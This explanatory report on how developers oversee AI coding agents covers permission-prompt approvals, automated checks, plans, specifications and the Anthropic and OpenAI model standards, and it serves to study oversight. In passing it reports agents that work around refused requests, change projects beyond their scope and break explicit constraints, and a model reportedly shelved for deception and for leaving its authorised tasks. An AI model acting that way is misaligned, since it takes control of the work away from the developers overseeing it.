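Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to explain why Claude Code would stop prompting by default on most of its subscription plans. An automated check would review the agent's actions instead.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. If 98% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

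The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is that they fell into the habit of approving, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. If it did not, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest from the start.

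The test probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not damage anything they owned, and they had no colleagues or customers to answer to. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because even early in the session, after few prompts, they missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

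The published results also cover only dangerous commands. Someone who refused every request would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need how often people and the check stopped safe commands. Anthropic was also defending a change that helps it sell long-running agents. It reports that customers who use the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though teams that adopt it early may differ from others in many ways.

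Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so mistakes in the manually approved sessions may have had more serious consequences.

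None of these weaknesses seems large enough to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. The test is good evidence that people who answer a stream of prompts catch few dangerous commands, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for a developer working on a system they are responsible for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A developer who makes one such decision a week can give it more thought than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

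### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its approval prompts carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

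Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a familiar, harmless command doesn't need close review. But 21% of developers often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without reviewing them closely.

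In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they understand agents and answer prompts. Of the survey respondents, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its reasoning trace, logs or record of steps. A majority (62.6%) had also doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

When asked about approval prompts, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. However, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

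These answers are hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6%. The testers had less reason to care, but the survey respondents may also have overestimated how careful they were. Reading also doesn't guarantee that developers will notice a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people supervising agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

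Salerno and colleagues recommend five changes to permission systems:

- **Make the important parts easier to find.** Developers want records of what an agent did, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Tools should pick out consequential actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used.
- **Don't treat repeated approval as a preference.** Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times may be tired or late, so a tool should not conclude that they want it to approve the next request for them.
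- **Show whether an action can be undone.** Deleting a file that has a backup is very different from an irreversible system change, and irreversible actions should carry stronger warnings.
- **Separate what the agent may do from what the user wanted.** One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.
- **Let people refuse an approach as well as an action.** Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits.

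The interviews support these proposals, but the study did not test them. Showing whether an action can be undone looks the most promising, because it gives developers a fact they need and often can't work out from the command. But a warning that appears too often would soon be as easy to ignore as the prompts.

### Rules written in advance

If people make poor decisions when an agent interrupts them, they might make better ones beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

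One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model had already let through eight actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model let some through | Wrote rules first |
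|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and the group with the model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt similarly in control.

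Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. These rules sent 199 of the 245 cases of overreach back to participants as prompts, and they approved 133. Only 15 cases went through automatically under "allow", and "never" blocked 31. If participants had approved the 199 prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the first group did. The shortfall therefore came from participants approving a larger share of prompts after writing their rules.

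It is less clear why they approved so much. Anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so more permissive participants were left to answer them, which may partly explain the approvals. This does not explain everything, because even counting the people who chose "never", the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action (35%). People who had written rules may have assumed that a request that still reached them was probably acceptable, or felt they had already dealt with safety. Yan did not test either explanation.

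The broad categories help explain why people chose "ask". A rule on spending covered both the airport ride they wanted and the lounge pass they had never requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both. All the actions involving private information were overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. Their choice was understandable because they did not know which actions were coming.

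Developers could do better with advance rules than these participants did, because they know their systems and can write narrow rules, such as one that never lets an agent connect to the live database. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even with prompts switched off. Permissions can also be narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, rather than to everything a tool could do. The study also lasted only about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. It is good evidence that an "ask" rule offers little protection by itself, but much weaker evidence against rules that allow or forbid an action without asking.

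### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent could also ask less often but at better moments. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. If people check only at the end, a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it. They then have to find the first error, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Checking every step would save them little effort over doing the work themselves.

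Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The whole task will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a person who checks only at the end will usually have mistakes to fix. A person who also checks after step five will find a mistake at that point 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5) and have at most five steps to search and redo. Zhou and colleagues built a model that calculates the fastest schedule of checks, given these savings and the time each check takes.

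In a study of 48 people supervising simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds. 81% of participants preferred these checks to a single check at the end. Completion time fell by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

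This suggests that the best time for developers to interrupt is early, before the agent builds on a misunderstanding. The exact savings won't carry over, because the simulated agents made far more mistakes than a good coding agent should on routine steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the ten-step task would succeed about 90% of the time, so extra checks would often waste time.

The model also measures only time, and no amount of extra time will restore a deleted database that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent. Some products already do something similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required active supervision on sensitive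 sites such as email.

### Why people question plans more than commands

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Part of the reason is probably that rejecting a plan can be a normal way to ask for a better one. A plan also has many parts that a developer might want to change, whereas most commands are safe steps in work the developer has already requested. The 13-fold gap therefore does not show that people are 13 times as attentive to plans.

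Developers may well be more attentive when approving plans than when approving commands. A plan describes the work in terms they already think in, such as which feature will change and how. To judge a command, they have to predict its effects, often while busy with something else. Plans also come less often, so approval has less chance to become automatic.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be because agents seldom attempt such commands, but developers may also be better at recognising a wrong direction than a dangerous command. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well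 as asking about individual actions.

An agent can depart from an approved plan or make mistakes in carrying it out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some developers treated the plan as an accurate representation of the agent's work because checking a plan is easier than reviewing code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a developer might approve a sound plan to delete old test data, and the agent might then run the deletion on the wrong server.

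### Preventing damage and deciding what to build

Automated checks may prevent damage better than people do because many dangerous actions look alike from one project to the next. Few developers want an agent to publish their passwords or wipe a live database, so a check can look for such actions without much information about the product. Repetition also doesn't make it less attentive. If the checks work well, replacing most prompts with them takes little real control away from developers, who were approving nearly everything anyway.

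Deciding what to build depends on things that only the developer or their colleagues may know. An agent adding a password reset to a medical site could run a hundred harmless commands and still build a feature that lets strangers find out who has an account. Any reviewer would be right to approve each command. A check can compare an action with the request, but it can't determine what the developer would have chosen for details the request left out.

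Removing prompts could even help with these decisions if developers spent the saved time on the plan and the design, but they could equally spend it starting more agents. Occasional prompts also make some developers look at what the agent is doing, and a few of them will notice that it has gone wrong. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

Asking a person to choose also does not guarantee that the person decides. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked through a data analysis with a coding agent. At four points they chose between two defensible options, one of which the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent was not over-reliance, since both options were reasonable, but it meant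 that most of the choices matched a random assignment. When the analysts later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

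## Which tools and working methods help developers decide?

Permission prompts appear only after the agent has chosen what to do, but developers can also influence its choices earlier or catch bad ones afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before delegating a task, plan the work with the agent, monitor it as it runs, and review the result.

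Researchers have proposed remedies for each form but have tested few of them on programmers. The largest measured benefit comes from asking developers to settle a few test cases before they read any code. Many teams already write plans and specifications for their agents, but there is much less evidence that these improve decisions.

### Limits set beforehand

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions that an agent is asked to follow from mechanisms that it cannot bypass. For example, a developer can instruct an agent not to delete any columns, or can enforce this by giving it a database account without permission to delete them. Agents often broke explicit constraints in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, so an instruction is weak protection against an irreversible action.

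The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed varied in how much they limited what their agents could do. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they relied on prompts instead of lasting instructions or settings.

A hard limit takes time to set up but almost none on each later task, unless it blocks something the developer wants. *Introducing Consort* (2026) argues that enforcement matters more than the quality of the specification, but it also presents a framework built around enforcement, so it is not independent evidence. A limit can only rule out actions the developer foresaw, and it does not help them choose between two permitted designs.

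### What a useful plan contains

Many coding agents have a plan mode for such choices. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which the part of the agent that drafts the plan has no tools for changing files. The developer approves the plan or sends it back with comments. If the agent later finds an unexpected problem, such as a conflict between two libraries, it can draft a new plan.

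*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects. The plans most often covered the steps, the files involved and the tests. A developer can follow the work from such a plan and still miss a decision, for example in a database migration, which changes the structure of a database and the data already in it.

Suppose a clinic's booking system records what happened to each appointment as free text, such as "cancelled by patient" or "doctor ill, cancelled". The developer asks an agent for a fixed list of statuses so the clinic can produce reports. The agent plans to add a column with four statuses (booked, attended, cancelled and missed), convert the old text, delete the old column, update the code and run the tests.

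This plan is clear and would probably work, but "cancelled" does not record who cancelled. If the clinic charges patients who cancel late, it needs the text the agent is about to delete. A more useful plan would include four things.

| Part of the plan | In this migration |
|---|---|
| The choice | Add the status column and keep the old text |
| The alternatives | Delete the old text immediately, or leave the database alone and sort the text into categories for each report |
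| The reason | The old text records who cancelled, and the four statuses do not |
| How to undo it | Write to both columns for a month, so that the code can return to the old one. Once the old column is gone, only a backup can restore the text |

The developer can now correct the reason if it is wrong, for example if the clinic records cancellation charges elsewhere. They can also see that deleting the old column is the one step that is hard to reverse, and postpone it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared the plan modes of Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline, and none let the user carry out just part of a plan, so approving only some steps may take another round of revision.

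Reading a plan like this is worth a good deal of time when the data matters, while a few seconds would be enough for a change to a button's colour. If a migration plan had a 5% chance of discarding something the clinic needs, the developer would notice half of such mistakes by reading the plan, and recovering from one took 40 hours, then reading it would save an hour on average (5% × 50% × 40 hours).

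No published experiment appears to have tested whether plans with these four parts lead to better decisions. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans* calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that many people read them, but it doesn't show whether they catch the choices that matter most. An agent could also describe the alternatives in a way that favours its own choice.

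### Specifications

A specification describes what the software should do and can outlast a single task. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), some teams just write a specification before the code. Others keep it up to date as the code changes, and some treat it as the source from which an agent generates the code.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, note that most evidence for the method comes from companies that sell tools for it. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and examined Reddit discussions and 266 active projects. They found that implementation details in a specification may help the agent but make the specification more likely to go out of date. Practitioners mainly described checking the specification against the code when they finished a change, not later. If the clinic's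 specification still lists the old column a year after someone deleted it, an agent may write code that tries to use it.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individual developers may benefit mainly from working out what they want before they delegate. If so, a developer working alone could get much of the benefit by writing a short note. Teams may need more than a note, since their benefits seem to depend on everyone using the same process.

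A thorough specification can take a lot of work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a project in which 14 rounds of refining the agent's specification and 17 rounds of checking the code against it led to 201 fixes before a person ran the program. The project had no comparison, so it is unclear how many of those faults an early trial run would have revealed with less work.

### Small steps

Few developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study watched agents work closely, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. Instead, they gave agents small tasks that had few side effects and were easy to test separately. One developer explained that specifying a function's inputs and outputs leaves an agent little to decide.

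When developers divide work into small tasks, they have to make decisions they might otherwise leave to the agent. They also lose less work if they stop the agent partway through a task. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. But each correction requires another review, because the agent may have changed something else at the same time.

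Many practitioners don't supervise coding agents closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% said they review changes step by step.

Small steps can also hide a large decision. If the clinic's migration is split into three tasks, the developer sees a new column, then a conversion, then the removal of a column the code no longer uses. That removal looks like tidying up. Another of Dhanorkar's interviewees said that an agent can make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. Small steps therefore work better with a written plan that records earlier decisions. The evidence for small steps comes from interviews, and no experiment appears to have compared them with larger tasks.

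### Tests that settle what the developer meant

A test can settle an ambiguous request before the developer reads any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that does this in four steps:

1. A model generates several versions of a function and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every version.
3. It shows the developer the test that divides the versions most evenly, and asks whether the test should pass.
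4. It removes the versions that behave differently from the developer's answer.

To choose the test, the tool counts how many versions pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If two of five versions pass and three fail, the test scores 2/3. If all five pass, it scores 0, because the answer would remove either no versions or all of them.

For example, one request was for a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. It is unclear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A developer can answer that question in seconds but might easily miss the difference in the code.

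Fakhoury and colleagues tested the tool with 15 programmers, most of them from academia. Each participant did three short tasks, one under each condition in the table. In each task, the assistant had five versions of a function, one of them correct. Participants had to say whether any version they saw was correct and, if so, which.

| | No questions | Judge whether a test should pass | Supply the expected result |
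|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and so were both reductions in mental load. The increase to 64% and the differences in time were not, but the questions did not appear to slow people down. The tool made the choice easier by leaving only three or four versions, but that does not explain the whole improvement, because going from five versions to three raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 20% to 33%.

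If a developer answers a test wrongly, the tool removes the correct code. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. All the participants who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those asked to supply the answer themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a proposed answer of 3.

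The study was small, and GPT-3.5 wrote the code. Current models would seldom get such short functions wrong, but they still have to guess what an ambiguous request means. The method also finds a question only where the model's versions of the code differ. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents nearly always made the same default choices as one another. If every version of the clinic's migration deletes the old text, no test of that behaviour will distinguish them, so the developer would have to think of the test without the tool's help.

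### Committing to a view first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement so that a person has to think before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist can serve this purpose. For example, a developer could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people, which did not involve programming. Unlike explanations, forcing functions (design features that prompt people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion) reduced over-reliance, though they did not eliminate it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome.

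People may not keep to a view even after committing to it. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, everyone decided first, but seeing the AI's reasoning still led people to make less use of information that only they had. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

No published experiment appears to have tested the method on programmers reviewing an agent's work. It seems most promising for a few decisions that depend on the programmers' knowledge of the product. Before opening the migration plan, the clinic's developer could spend two minutes listing what the clinic uses the old records for. That list might include late-cancellation charges, which the agent has no information about.

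The method would probably fail if developers used it on every change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that forcing them to stop without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time for the riskiest cases. The method would also do little for developers who do not know the technology well enough to have a view.

### Highlighting code that may need changing

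An assistant could help developers use their time well by marking the code most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting, one for tokens the model had given a low probability and one for tokens programmers were likely to edit.

A low probability can be misleading because it may mean only that the model had many good options. A new variable could have dozens of suitable names, each with a low probability, and none would be a mistake. To find the tokens people were likely to edit, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code beforehand, then highlighted those that at least four out of six had changed.

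Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |

People were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The speed advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden a larger gain in speed.

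These highlights were also close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would need to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected, and would presumably do worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of programmers' edits.

Even good highlights may encourage people to stop looking too soon. In one program, the only highlight marked an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in a case the tests did not cover. Highlights also cannot point to a missing check or test, because they mark existing code.

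### Linking claims to evidence

After an agent finishes its work, a tool could link each claim in the agent's report to the evidence for it. Two experiments tested similar tools outside programming, with different results.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool for checking answers from agents that search the web. It picks out the pages behind an answer, restores the filters and searches the agent used, and highlights the relevant parts. The user can then change a filter or search again on the same page. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the agent's full log.

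| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| When the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| When the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the increase in accuracy was not (*p* = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, and the earlier study of agent logs found a similar risk.

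In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found that showing people evidence can lower their trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. Their tool breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches them to the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit AI-written text. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary source links, but their reliance hardly differed (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means they left the text unchanged). The participants also found PaperTrail less usable than the links.

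This measure of reliance is based on how many words people changed, not on whether they corrected errors. Rewriting a sound sentence would have lowered the score, even though leaving it alone is appropriate reliance. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the evidence, but it does show that a drop in trust isn't enough to conclude that a tool has improved their decisions.

For code, an experiment would need to show that developers accept fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones, and how long the checking takes. It should include links to real but irrelevant evidence, such as a test that ran before the agent's last edit. The links should probably also let developers act on the evidence, as HANSEL's do. For example, if the agent reports that the clinic's migration lost nothing, the developer could open the query behind that claim and change it to count cancellations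 made by the clinic. They would then find that the new column can't be used to get that count.

### Maps of an agent-built project

A diff shows which lines changed but not how the parts of a system now fit together. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that draws a map of a project after each change an agent makes and colours the parts and connections that the agent added, altered or removed. A developer who asked for a confirmation email can see at a glance whether the agent also changed the login or payment system, then zoom in to check.

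Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. They said it helped them see whether changes stayed within what they had asked for and notice unexpected restructuring. It seemed to raise their confidence in their own evaluation more than their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues regard that as the main benefit of such tools. However, the study had no comparison group, and confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, as happened with HANSEL.

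The study of *Vibe-GUIDE* randomly assigned 16 developers to an agent with a live map of the project or to the same agent with only a chat window. Both groups completed all three tasks and had similar scores on the main comprehension test. The developers with the map better understood how the parts were related, but they found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. With eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in comprehension.

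Maps also leave out details. A model draws Vibe-GUIDE's map with a target of at most eight modules, while Rasoi shows only the main parts and explicit connections. Either tool might show that the clinic's reports now use a new column, but probably not that the new column contains less information than the old one.

### Changing the review itself

Another proposal, which is untested, would change what reviewers look at. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers focus on an agent's key decisions, assumptions and justifications, since they cannot read all the code. This would help with the clinic's migration if the agent listed deleting the text as a decision. If the agent did not recognise it as one, the reviewer would be less likely to find the deletion than if they had read the code.

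*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review process with a series of AI-assisted stages and people in charge of the key decisions. This process is also untested. The paper cites a finding that reviewers who use AI raise more minor issues but no more serious ones, so raising more issues does not necessarily make a review better.

Developers have also suggested simpler working methods. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 online posts about low-quality AI-generated content in software development. Some teams refuse to review pull requests of 500 lines or more, or require authors to review their own code first. Others have the author explain the code in a live meeting. Colleagues would soon notice if the author couldn't answer questions about the code, but the meeting also takes up their time.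 The posts describe these methods but don't test them.

### How the remedies compare

In the table, "untested" means that no published experiment appears to have measured the remedy's effect on programmers' decisions or understanding.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Evidence among programmers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the agent cannot bypass | Control | Untested as an aid to decisions | Setting them up, and blocked work |
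| Plans with alternatives, reasons and a way to undo the change | Control | Untested | Reading time before each large change |
| Written specifications | Control | Interviews and project files, no experiment | Writing them and keeping them current |
| Small steps | Judgement | Untested, but interviewees favour them | Dividing the work and repeated reviews |
| Tests that settle the meaning of a request | Judgement and control | 15 people, with 84% correct answers against 40% | A wrong answer removes correct code |
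| Committing to a view first | Judgement | Untested | Delay and frustration |
| Highlighting code likely to need editing | Judgement | 30 people, with some gain in speed but no clear gain in accuracy | Less attention to unmarked or missing code |
| Claims linked to evidence | Judgement | Untested | Possible false confidence and a cluttered display |
| Maps of the project | Comprehension | 16 people in an experiment and 12 in a week's trial, with mixed results | Mental effort |
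| Review of decisions instead of all the code | Judgement and control | Untested | Unlisted decisions may go unnoticed |
| Staged review with people at key points | Judgement and control | Untested | Time at each stage |
| Limits on pull request size | Judgement | Untested | Dividing up large changes |
| Live explanations by the author | Comprehension | Untested | Colleagues' time |

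## How should a model treat decisions that belong to the developer?

Plan modes, permission rules and test questions are part of the tool around a model, and they control only some of what the model does. A permission rule can stop an agent from deleting a table, but it can't make the agent mention that it guessed when choosing a login library, which depends on how the model itself behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for how their models should behave. These standards agree on most points that matter to developers, but the models often fall short of them, and developers still need a more exact idea of when an agent should interrupt.

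### The two companies' standards

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the core values in the 29 October 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character. For coding decisions, the two documents differ little in practice.

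| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| The user's choices | Raise concerns, then respect the decision | Raise overlooked consequences, but don't decide for the user |
| Scope | Do only what people have asked for and authorised | Control and communicate side effects, and don't get round a restriction by delegating |
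| Asking | Avoid costly waits where possible, but pause before destructive actions | Check if the person might not endorse the request on reflection, and clarify or offer a safer alternative where needed |
| Reporting | Be honest about what was and wasn't done, and about mistakes | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |

The test of what someone would endorse on reflection is hard to apply because developers with different needs might type equally short requests. Someone who wants a script to rename holiday photos would probably be happy never to understand it, while someone who will be on call for a payment service would probably want to understand its code. Anthropic similarly notes in the constitution that some people who ask for help with code want to learn to program and others don't.

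In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI allows a model to help a user reconsider, but not to treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have made. For example, if a developer tells an agent to delete a slow test, the agent can point out that no other test catches double charges. If the developer still wants it gone, the agent should delete it and not secretly keep a copy running elsewhere.

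OpenAI has also changed its rules on side effects. The October 2025 version listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). Users could not override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects then, but according to Mowshowitz, they now can. This makes sense for a developer who is experimenting on a disposable copy of a system and doesn't care what breaks.

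A separate rule, which users can't override, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. That matters for coding agents because a staging environment can look much like the live one. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since direct effects can do just as much harm.

### Standards and behaviour

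Both companies acknowledge that their models' behaviour can differ from what their documents describe. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In 2026 tests by Fang, Huang and their colleagues, agents seldom asked about missing requirements or limits, which suggests that the shortfall is large. Agents did much better when Li and colleagues told them to ask, so part of the problem seems to be that models don't ask by default. A developer can partly correct this by adding one line to the project's instructions that tells the model to ask.

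Whether a model stays within scope has also affected a company's decision to release it. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that alignment tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

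If these reports are right, a model can become more capable of working alone without becoming better at respecting limits. The decision suggests that OpenAI was willing to delay a product partly for this reason. We can't tell from it how often the model overstepped, or whether it did so in ordinary programming. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI, since Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use.

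### When to ask

Neither company wants an agent that asks about everything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents should fill gaps in underspecified instructions while controlling side effects. Deciding which gaps to fill is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to give much guidance on hard cases.

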